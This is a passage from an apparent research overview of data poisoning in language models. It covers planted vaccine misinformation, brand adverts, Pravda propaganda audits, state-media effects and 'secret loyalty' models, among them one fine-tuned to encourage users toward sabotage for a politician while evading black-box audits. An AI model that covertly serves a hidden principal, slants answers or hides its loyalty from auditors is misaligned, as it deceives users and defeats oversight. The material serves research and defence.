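The scenario also gives its attackers more access than an outsider would have. Someone with a foothold inside the company might be able to replace the model itself, which Banerjee and Aarne list as a separate threat. They describe poisoning pre-training data from outside as a "spray and pray" operation with uncertain results.

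Choosing the victims is also difficult. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that a backdoor targeting American software in general might activate so often that the developer's tests would expose it. One of their alternatives is a secret phrase that insiders would place in the files of target companies. That would make the backdoor easier to hide, but the attackers would again need access to each target, which they had hoped to avoid.

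### Flaws that fit each program

The scenario requires a model that can devise a suitable flaw for any program it works on. Schuster and colleagues planted only a fixed choice between a few settings, and Hu and colleagues planted only a single command.

Hu and colleagues say they have not shown that an attacker could plant flaws tailored to each codebase as durably as a fixed command. A model can memorise a command from many repetitions, but to write a tailored flaw it has to learn a general aim from the poisoned text and apply it to programs the attacker did not foresee.

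Tran and colleagues' results suggest that a model can learn part of this. Their model wrote new code for real programs it had not seen, and most of that code had the same type of weakness. But they taught it with thousands of examples at the very end of its training, and they did not choose flaws to suit particular targets. An outsider would have to teach the behaviour much earlier, with a tiny share of the data, and the behaviour would have to survive everything the developer did afterwards.

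## False medical facts and favoured products in everyone's answers

Making a model repeat one false claim or recommend one brand is simpler than making it put a suitable flaw in every program, because the same answer works for every user. A company might want chatbots to prefer its products, and an opponent of vaccination might want them to exaggerate the risks of a vaccine. Governments can use the same method for propaganda.

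These attacks usually have no trigger other than the subject of the question, because the attacker wants to reach people asking ordinary questions, who will never type a secret string. Zhang and colleagues left out the trigger for this reason in their test of favoured products and false facts.

### Vaccine misinformation in the training data

Alber, Yang and colleagues tested the medical version of this attack in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They used AI to generate 150,000 articles of medical misinformation in 24 hours. They then replaced small parts of the Pile, a public training dataset that includes large collections of medical research, with these articles.

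The study covered 60 medical topics, which came up an average of more than 200,000 times each in the data. Changing even half a percent of one topic's mentions would mean altering over 1,000 of them, so the researchers looked for the smallest amount of misinformation that still had an effect. They never found a lower limit, according to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica report. When vaccine misinformation made up 0.01% of the training tokens, over 10% of the model's answers contained wrong information, and at 0.001%, over 7% of answers were still harmful.

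The smaller amount was one million tokens out of 100 billion, in 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the researchers as finding "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content" at this level. If that means percentage points, a clean model would have given harmful answers 2% to 3% of the time, and poisoning more than doubled the rate. If it means 4.8% more than the clean model's rate, the clean model gave harmful answers about 7% of the time and poisoning changed the rate little. The first reading fits better with the researchers' conclusion that such models are a danger to patients.

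Either way, fewer than one in ten of the poisoned model's answers were harmful. Souly and colleagues created a working gibberish backdoor with less than half as many tokens, so false facts seem harder to plant than gibberish.

Kowatek reports that the harm also spread to medical topics the researchers had not targeted. An attacker targeting vaccine advice could therefore damage a model's advice on other subjects, which would hurt more patients but make the attack easier to notice.

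Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles costing less than $100. This assumes that the attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, so 20 times as much data requires 20 times as many articles. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share. If the same is true here, the attack could take far fewer articles, but their experiments did not involve false facts. NYU Langone, the hospital system where Alber's team works, says the researchers injected misinformation into models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, but their estimate of what an attack on Llama 2 would cost suggests that they had not carried one out.

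### What the standard medical tests missed

The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the standard public benchmarks for medical models. One likely reason is that these benchmarks cover many areas of medicine, so a model that is wrong about a few subjects loses few marks. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark scores should not be the main evidence that a medical model is safe, and recommends also checking answers against databases of medical knowledge.

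Alber and colleagues had built a check of this kind from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between concepts, such as a drug and a disease it treats. Their program compares a model's answers with these links almost as fast as the model writes them. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of harmful outputs, a measure called sensitivity. Sensitivity does not measure false alarms, and a checker that often flagged sound advice would be of little use to a busy doctor.

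The check works with any model and runs on ordinary consumer hardware. It doesn't require knowing that someone has poisoned the model, so it could also catch errors with other causes. But it needs an agreed set of facts, and no such set exists for deciding whether a chatbot recommends one brand of headphones too often.

### Whether a planted claim reaches the finished model

Alber and colleagues put the misinformation into the dataset themselves. Graf and colleagues estimated how much text posted in public comment sections would get into a training dataset by the ordinary route. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 web pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of those pages to plain text, and 5.5% of the surviving ones passed the filters for Dolma 3. The chance that an attempt on any given page succeeds is therefore

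0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the dataset would have to try posting comments on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automation. The real number may be higher, because some websites block automated comments in ways that the researchers, who attacked no live sites, could not see.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the poison meant to cause gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted claims kept their meaning. That makes sense, since a good rewrite preserves what a text claims.

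Later training seems to be a bigger obstacle. Clean fine-tuning removed most of the brand preference from the 1.3-billion-parameter model, leaving 2.3 percentage points at a poisoning rate of 0.001% and only 2.6 at a rate a hundred times higher. In the smallest model, which had 65 million parameters, the same increase in poison raised the remaining preference from 1.8 points to 7.4. If this trend holds for larger models, a preference planted in pre-training might almost disappear from a large commercial chatbot, though results from models this small are not enough to tell.

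### Adverts in answers about something else

An attacker who can poison post-training data avoids much of this dilution, because less training follows. Shu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, made models mention McDonald's by poisoning 1% to 10% of a set of 52,000 instructions and answers. The attack had no trigger. They tested the models on about 15,000 human-written instructions from a separate dataset.

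The models mentioned McDonald's more often as the share of poisoned training data rose, and the larger models were more susceptible. They also mentioned it in response to requests that had nothing to do with food. When asked for Sweden's most famous companies, one poisoned model listed McDonald's first. The mentions were not always favourable. When asked for an unpopular opinion, a poisoned model gave the example that McDonald's is a terrible fast food chain.

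In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) measured how far such behaviour spreads from one model to another. They poisoned 50 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples (0.5%) to make a 9-billion-parameter teacher model advertise an invented company, then trained a 2-billion-parameter student model on the teacher's answers. Clean versions of both models never mentioned the company.

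| Model | Answers with the advert, tasks like the poisoned ones | Answers with the advert, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned teacher | 69.2% | 5.6% |
| Student | 73.6% | 33.4% |

The teacher's adverts appeared mostly in familiar kinds of task, but the student's also appeared in a third of its answers to unfamiliar ones. This is probably because the student's training data contained far more adverts. Only 0.5% of the teacher's training examples were poisoned, whereas the student was trained entirely on the teacher's answers, most of which contained the advert. A company that trains small models on a larger one's answers could therefore make a minor problem much worse.

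The experiment favoured the attacker in some respects. The training set was small, and the teacher was trained on it for ten passes. The attacker also had a sample of the kinds of question later used to train the student.

*Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes adverts even less related to the poisoned training examples. The examples were about organic chemistry, but the resulting model recommended NordVPN, an internet privacy service, in its answers.

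### Brand names that appear only on a trigger

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) made the widest comparison of models. They poisoned 3% of a preference dataset to make 22 models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration, then measured how much more often each model did so than a clean version. Averaged over the four subjects, the increase ranged from under 1 percentage point for Yi-1.5-9B to about 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were more vulnerable in the Qwen 2.5 family but less vulnerable in the Yi 1.5 family.

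This attack used a trigger, unlike those of Shu et al. and Chaudhari et al. Without the trigger, most models mentioned the four subjects about as often as clean models did, so these results are weak evidence about whether poisoning can slant everyone's answers. A company advertising to the public would gain little from a chatbot that named it only when users happened to type the trigger.

Fu and colleagues also varied the amount of poison, and concluded that even a minimal amount can substantially change a model's behaviour. The formulas they fitted to their results suggest otherwise. For mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8B, the share of answers *f* depends on the poisoning rate *r* roughly as

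*f* = e^(143.37*r* − 7.41).

Without poisoning, 0.06% of answers mention the target. The share is still only 0.07% when 0.1% of the data is poisoned, but it rises to 4.5% at 3% poison and 79% at 5%, the highest rate tested. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about four, so the attack has almost no effect until the attacker controls several percent of the data. The curve differs between models and subjects, but an outsider is unlikely to control that much of a large company's preference data.

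### Reaching other people through search

A jailbreak changes only the answers the attacker receives, so the real alternative to poisoning is to publish something that other people's chatbots will look up. Many businesses openly practise *generative engine optimisation*, which means rewriting web content so that AI search tools rank it higher in their answers. This takes no access to training data.

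Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, tested it on current chatbots. They published web pages for 80 invented brands, with six products each. The six had the same specifications and almost the same price, and differed only in their descriptions and reviews. One product kept its original text, and the other five were each rewritten with a different strategy. By chance, each product would come first about 17% of the time. Products rewritten with the most successful strategy came first for 66.3% of brands on Gemini, 67.5% on Grok and 76.3% on ChatGPT.

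These effects are much larger than the 2.6 points that remained in the biggest model after clean fine-tuning, and attackers did not have to wait for a new model to produce them in commercial AI products. But Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the same text directly instead of visiting the pages, usually ranked the promoted products last. The winning strategy had also used some of ChatGPT's rankings as feedback.

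A more important limitation is that the researchers gave the chatbots the pages' addresses. A real seller's page first has to turn up in the search, and Kong and colleagues cite earlier work in which the gains from rewriting could disappear at that stage.

Rewritten pages can also promote products that don't suit the buyer. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave recommendation agents 600 shopping requests, each with a set of supposedly retrieved sources. Rewriting a single source controlled by the seller raised the rate at which a flawed product entered the top three by up to 83.2 percentage points. Some of these products failed a requirement the user had stated. Making the model check important claims against supporting and conflicting evidence before ranking products reduced the effect by up to 39.2 points, but did not eliminate it.

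The misleading source in that experiment was already among the documents the agent read. Similarly, an attacker might plant a document in a retrieval database, the private collection that an organisation gives its chatbot to search. A hospital's database might hold treatment guidelines, and anyone who can add a document to it can slant the answers given to every doctor whose question brings that document up. For medical tools that look things up, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes instructions hidden in retrieved content as "often more pressing than data poisoning".

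A seller who wants assistants to favour its products therefore often has an alternative to poisoning. People who ask for buying advice usually need current products and prices, so an assistant has good reason to search, and a seller can change a web page in an afternoon. Poisoning keeps its advantage when the assistant does not search, or when the slanted material has little to do with the question. For example, a question about planning a dinner party is unlikely to bring up a fast food company's website, but the model that Shu and colleagues poisoned answered one by suggesting a McDonald's-themed party.

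False medical facts are a stronger case, because many people ask health questions that a model can answer without searching. The answer to all four questions of the replacement test can be "yes". But an attacker with access to the weights would not need poisoned data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes planting false biomedical facts by altering 1.1% of a model's weights.

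### Who would notice the slant

Unlike a backdoor with a secret trigger, this kind of slant can appear in answers to anyone who asks about the subject, including journalists, doctors and rival companies. How likely they are to notice it depends on its size and on whether they know what an unbiased answer would look like.

The invented company in Chaudhari and colleagues' experiment would be easy to spot. Even on unfamiliar tasks, where the teacher mentioned it in 5.6% of answers, a tester who asked 50 questions would have a 94% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.944⁵⁰). But the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on a standard test of general knowledge, so a developer who looked only at those scores would miss it.

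A slight preference for a real brand is much harder to detect. After fine-tuning, Graf and colleagues' largest model favoured the attacker's brand in 54.0% of comparisons, against 51.3% for the clean model. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, a tester would need more than 5,000 comparisons on each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Outsiders also have no clean copy of a commercial model to compare it with. A preference this slight would be worth little to the attacker in any single answer but might be valuable across millions.

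Attackers can also limit the slant to one kind of task. In a second experiment, Chaudhari and colleagues poisoned only 25 examples, all summaries of product reviews. The teacher then put the advert in 69.4% of such summaries and the student in 76.9%. Neither included it in any other task, so a tester would have missed it without asking for a summary of a product review.

People may also notice the errors but misjudge their cause. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a hypothetical hospital network whose AI system misses early lung cancers more often in some groups of patients because an insider has poisoned its training images. The errors resemble known inequalities in health care, so nobody discovers the cause for years. Similarly, a doctor who caught a chatbot repeating vaccine misinformation could report the error, but could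 not tell from the answer whether anyone had planted it, because models can also learn such misinformation from the ordinary web.

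## Propaganda aimed at chatbots: the Pravda network

Like advertisers, governments may want to slant the answers chatbots give everyone, and one pro-Russian campaign may already be trying to do so. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that publish pro-Russian material in many languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024. The Decoder reports that the agency traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

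According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites republish material from sources such as Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing their own stories. About 40 of the sites are in Russian and have domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine.

### Who the websites are for

*A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the US group American Sunlight Project, popularized the claim that the network publishes for machines. The group investigated 108 new domains and subdomains and concluded that the network seemed designed to flood large language models with pro-Kremlin content, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

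The evidence for this is mostly circumstantial. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, almost 10,000 a day, far more than human readers could want. But automatic translation makes articles easy to produce, whatever their purpose. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". So people in Moscow have had the idea, though this doesn't prove it explains Pravda's output.

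The most widely quoted figure about the network comes from an audit by Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. According to heise online's *Poisoning training data*, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gives a failure rate of 24% on Pravda's claims. Failures include cases where the chatbot gave no answer, so the share of false answers was at most 24%.

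NewsGuard suggested that the claims could reach chatbots through training data or live web searches, but some later accounts mentioned only training. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, for example, cites the 33% figure after stating that companies train their chatbots on the network's content. The figure doesn't show that the chatbots were trained on this content, because it measures only what they answered, not where they got it.

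### Questions that only propagandists have answered

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a research note in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much less repetition. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and got 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the link to support a false claim. Most of the rest warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation campaign, but about a third presented Pravda as one side in a set of conflicting reports.

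Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to *data voids*, subjects on which reputable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for such a subject finds mainly the sites spreading the story. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard, and another five closely matched obscure Pravda stories. The other three concerned well-known false claims that news organisations had already debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. The questions about obscure stories produced 20 links to Pravda in 160 answers, NewsGuard's questions produced 14 in 160, and the questions about well-known claims produced none in 96.

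The note also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions or its rules for scoring answers. According to Alyukov and colleagues, NewsGuard had also counted some answers that identified the claim as disinformation. The two results are still compatible. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, pointed out that propaganda does best on obscure topics, which would produce high rates in one audit and low rates in another.

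A propagandist could also create a data void by inventing a story that nobody else has reason to cover. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda works this way, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. They concede that their sample was small and their choice of claims was narrow.

### Audits from 2026

The largest audit so far, described in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), supports the lower figures. Five leading models gave nearly 90,000 answers to 6,000 questions that software had generated from Kremlin propaganda and news about Ukraine. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the question was about one of those narratives, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view also questioned it.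 Different models did best on different measures. Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin views, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with them.

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), reached a very different figure by asking only about data voids. GDI tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that pro-Kremlin sites were promoting and mainstream media had barely covered. Each model gave 128 answers about false or contested claims, and about 70% of the answers repeated the claim.

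However, GDI counted a claim as repeated even if the model named its source and added a warning. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it and Claude in 28%, or about 34% and 20% of all their answers. The latter two figures are fairer to compare with the 5% from Alyukov and colleagues, who counted only answers that confirmed a claim. The answers also varied widely. Mistral gave eight answers to the question of whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, ranging from finding no evidence to stating it as fact.

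The British think tank Demos studied a different source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and the EU has sanctioned. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, about one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported or amplified the organisation's claims. Another 31% used its narratives without saying where they came from, and 52% directly rebutted them.

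| Audit | What the questions were about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false stories spread by Pravda | 33% repeated a false claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | Ten narrow claims and three well-known ones | 5% supported a false claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | About 17% supported or amplified a claim |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated a claim, 20% to 34% as true |
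| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Under 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives |

The choice of questions probably explains most of the disagreement, although the models and scoring rules differed too. If one in 50 questions about Ukraine fell into a data void, where chatbots present a false claim as true 34% of the time, and chatbots never did so on other questions, the overall rate would be 0.7%. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often users ask such questions. The wording also matters, since ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, found that ChatGPT cited more Russian sources when the question was biased.

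### Learned in training or found in a search

A chatbot may repeat a Pravda story because it learned the story in training or because it found it in a web search. Only the first would be training-data poisoning. The remedies also differ. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), notes that a company can block a website from its chatbot's searches, but removing something from a model's weights may require expensive retraining.

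Audits of finished chatbots are poorly suited to telling these causes apart. Greene and Shapiro's audit is useful mainly as an upper limit, since training and search together produced agreement in fewer than 10% of answers. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the US think tank FDD, measured only which sources chatbots cited, because bias is hard to define and the influence of poisoned training data is hard to measure.

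A link is good evidence that a chatbot searched, but a false claim without a link has no clear source. Alyukov and colleagues found that 17 of the 21 answers supporting a false claim did not use a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the 21 answers, while almost all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Data voids explain Copilot's links well, but Gemini's errors might have come from other websites, from training or from guessing.

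The dates are better evidence. Russia's defence ministry announced the capture of Volnoye in July 2026, and by August both models GDI tested were repeating the claim. That was almost certainly too soon for either to have learned it in training. Claude also referred to reports it had found.

The dates also make it unlikely that training explains NewsGuard's 33%. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pre-training, and found only 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site as of November 2024. The chatbots in the March 2025 audit must have learned mostly from text collected before November 2024. Pravda's own English pages can therefore hardly have influenced them much through Common Crawl, though companies also collect web pages themselves, and the chatbots may have learned some of the false stories from the outlets that Pravda copies.

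As with DeepSeek's R1, the most direct test would be to ask the same model the same questions many times, with search on and then verifiably off. Alyukov and colleagues instead used the chatbots' standard web versions because they wanted to know what ordinary users would see.

If the model still repeated some false claims with search off, researchers could ask it about newly invented claims, which are not in its training data, to measure how often a leading question alone produces agreement. Attributing any agreement above that rate to Pravda would require comparison with a second model trained without Pravda's sites.

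GDI approximated part of this test by giving Claude a list of 191 websites to exclude from its searches. These sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim barely changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is too small to show much, but other websites may have carried the same claims.

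### How much propaganda gets into training data

The number of English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl grew from 37 to about 40,000 in a year. DFRLab concludes that this will "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy.

That is more than the evidence supports. Each monthly release of Common Crawl covers roughly 2 billion pages, so 40,000 pages would be 0.002% of one release. DFRLab also cites Souly and colleagues' 250-document result, but that was about making models produce gibberish, not changing the opinions they express. However, Alber and colleagues' vaccine misinformation did have some effect at a similarly small share of the training data. Pravda's pages could matter most on subjects that few other web pages cover.

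DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has had no post-training, by giving it the opening sentence of older propaganda and checking whether it could continue the text. DFRLab could not test whether the model had learned from Pravda, because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of Pravda's articles appeared.

The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta may have filtered out those pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. A model that can recite an article when given its first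 sentence also won't necessarily present the article's claims as true when a user asks about them.

Graf and colleagues' work on public comment sections gives a better idea of how much planted text a developer's filters remove. Three sets of filters caused most of the losses after text extraction. Simple rules on things such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages with planted comments, a check for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the rest. Together they kept 5.5% of the pages with planted comments and 7.2% of the pages with genuine ones, so they did little to single out the planted text.

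Graf and colleagues estimate that 0.13% of attempts succeed overall. They point out that poisoning that share of Common Crawl would affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. They also tested planting text through automated adverts, and none of it reached the dataset. All of these estimates come from simulations with one public set of filters, and a large company's own filters may be stricter.

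Propaganda that gets into the training data may also have no effect on the model. When Graf and colleagues planted text in the most natural-looking of their three formats, clean fine-tuning removed all of the resulting brand preference from their largest model.

Developers can filter Pravda out of training data more easily than scattered comments, because it publishes on its own domains. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes an open model for European languages, reports excluding websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. Blocking domains would not remove comments on reputable pages, so Graf and colleagues suggest that developers filter comments separately from the main text.

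### State media and the language of the question

The best evidence that propaganda in training data changes a model's answers concerns ordinary state media. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for long passages from news that the Chinese authorities had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

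Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were copies elsewhere on the web, so a developer who blocked those sites would fail to filter out most of this material.

Waight and colleagues measured the effect of scripted Chinese news by further pre-training the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on it, then applying standard post-training in English. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Other state-controlled news on similar topics had a weaker effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

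This experiment isolates training as the cause, because the researchers changed only the training data. But Llama 2's earlier training included little Chinese, and the extra text came at the end of pre-training, so the effect on a commercial model may be smaller. For commercial models, the researchers had to rely on indirect evidence. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language, and had nine research assistants compare them without knowing which was which. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions unrelated to China.

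The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries that are each home to most of the world's speakers of the local language, models gave more favourable answers about the government in that language, relative to English, where the press was less free. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5. Differences in what ordinary people write in each language could explain some of this, and Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their studies is conclusive on its own. They also do not think governments have so far intended to influence models this way, so most of this influence would not count as poisoning.

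*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examined pages from state-run and publicly funded news sites in a large collection of English web text. Outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of these pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise happened because independent broadcasters such as the BBC blocked the programs that collect pages. State media as a whole made up only 0.19% of all English pages in the collection in 2025, but their share was 7.8% in Belarusian and 17.8% in Uyghur.

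Adapting a model to a country's language does not reliably protect it from propaganda. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested four open-weight models on ten Russian narratives about the war in Ukraine. Different groups had adapted the models from the same base model for different languages. When questioned in Russian, a model adapted for Ukrainian resisted the narratives least, and the one adapted for Russian rejected them most firmly.

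### When a propagandist would need the training data

For a short campaign about recent events, live search works better for a propagandist than poisoning. The claim about Volnoye appeared in chatbots' answers within weeks. A claim planted in training data would not appear until the next model came out, and by then few people might still be asking about the village. Search also works for longer-running disputes. When Li and colleagues gave a model one country's state media to consult, its answers about disputed territories moved towards that country's claims.

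Training could matter more for models that people use without search, such as open-weight models on their own computers. It could also matter for a model's general leanings, because a few planted pages would make little difference to a search on a question like whether China is an autocracy, which returns many independent sources. Waight and colleagues' experiment suggests that training can shift a model's answers to many such questions at once, including ones that nobody planned for. For the aim of shifting general leanings, the answer to all four questions of the replacement test is "yes". But Waight and colleagues' evidence concerns governments that control much of what people publish in a language, and Pravda has no such control over English.

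A campaign like Pravda would face less competition in languages with little text online, and Graf and colleagues warn that developers of models for those languages are especially vulnerable. Filtering can't fully solve the problem, because some of the text that would balance the propaganda doesn't exist. As *TildeOpen LLM* points out, Russian law suppresses writing that contradicts the state's account of the war, so a model trained on Russian web pages would learn a one-sided version even if its developer removed every Pravda page.

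## A model that secretly serves someone

The models that Waight and colleagues trained on Chinese state media wrote more favourably about China's government but did nothing else to help it. A model with a secret loyalty would look for ways to help a particular person or organisation in whatever work it was doing. It might recommend a supplier, leave a fact out of a briefing or weaken a program, depending on what would help most at the time.

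In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Kwon and colleagues call the beneficiary the principal, which could be a government, a company or an executive at an AI developer. A loyalty counts as secret only if someone created it on purpose without telling the model's operators, auditors or users. A shop's chatbot that openly promotes the shop's goods is therefore loyal, but not secretly loyal. An accidental leaning doesn't count either. For example, xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions, which xAI called unintended.

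An attacker who plants an ordinary backdoor chooses its trigger and the model's response in advance. With a planted loyalty, the attacker chooses only whose interests the model should advance, and the model determines when and how to do so. Defenders may therefore have no fixed trigger or output to look for.

### From a fixed trigger to the model's own judgement

Real cases could fall anywhere between these two extremes. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (May 2026), in which Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues summarize their paper, says that loyalties vary in how widely they activate, from responding to a single password to constantly watching for opportunities, and in how freely the model chooses its actions. The table gives invented examples in which the principal is a village bakery.

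| | One fixed action | Whatever would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Activates on a narrow trigger | When a user mentions the village fair, the model adds a sentence recommending the bakery. | When a user mentions the fair, the model might suggest giving the bakery the best stall or putting its bread on the menu. |
| Watches every conversation for an opening | The model adds the same sentence to any conversation where it would seem natural. | The model might route a walking tour past the bakery, or talk a rival out of opening nearby, and do nothing if someone seems likely to notice. |

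A model that adds a sentence about the bakery only when someone mentions the fair has an ordinary backdoor that happens to benefit somebody. Researchers worry most about a model that monitors every conversation and chooses its own actions, but nobody has yet reported building one.

Banerjee and Aarne rank these threats in a similar order. They consider political bias the least concerning way to subvert a model, because testers can find it by asking many political questions. They are more concerned about backdoors, which are already feasible and can stay dormant during tests. They consider sophisticated secret loyalties the most severe long-term threat, since a model that schemes for someone would also try to hide its loyalty. Their view of bias holds when the bias is strong, but a slight bias, such as the brand preference left in Graf and colleagues' largest model, is hard to find.

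### Three models loyal to a politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first test models with narrow secret loyalties. They fine-tuned three versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each was meant to favour one politician by encouraging users who expressed extreme views to go through with acts they were considering, such as sabotage, that would benefit that politician. In all other conversations, it was meant to behave like an ordinary assistant.

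The trigger was a situation that could develop over several messages, so it was broader than a password. The action was fairly narrow because the model had to fit its encouragement to the conversation but did not have to think of other ways to help the politician.

All three models learned the behaviour about equally well, encouraging the user in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of 200 test conversations, counting a conversation if any reply did so. The rate was at most 2.5% when the user had not expressed such views, and at most 1% when the act would have benefited a different politician. These rates may be slightly too high, because another AI model did the scoring. In a sample of 50 conversations, it disagreed with a human five times, and each time it scored a conversation as showing loyalty when the human did not.

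The training data consisted of about 60,000 artificial conversations, including many in which the model was supposed to refuse. In 19% of conversations, a 7-billion-parameter model trained without these refusals also encouraged acts that would benefit other politicians, mostly ones who resembled the intended politician. It seems to have learned loyalty to a political camp instead of a person.

In that first experiment, poisoned examples made up about 65% of the training data, far more than most attackers could hope to insert. Lamerton and Roger therefore trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on data with larger amounts of ordinary conversation.

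| Poisoning rate | Test conversations in which the model acted for the politician | Poisoned examples among those the monitor rated most worrying |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 1 of 3 |

Dilution made little difference to how often the loyalty appeared, and the differences between the three poisoning rates are small enough to be chance. Each model saw about 48,000 poisoned examples during training whatever the rate, so at the lowest rate it saw roughly 1.5 million examples in total. The experiment shows that adding clean data does not easily weaken a loyalty, much as Souly and colleagues found for simpler backdoors, but it doesn't show that a small amount of poisoned data is enough to create one.

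Questioning the finished models from outside mostly failed to reveal the loyalty, especially when the testers did not know which politician to ask about.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random examples from each dataset and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate how worrying each was from 1 to 5. The last column of the table shows how many of the examples rated 5 were poisoned. They conclude that this kind of monitoring reliably identifies poisoned data, because even one flagged example could prompt an investigation.

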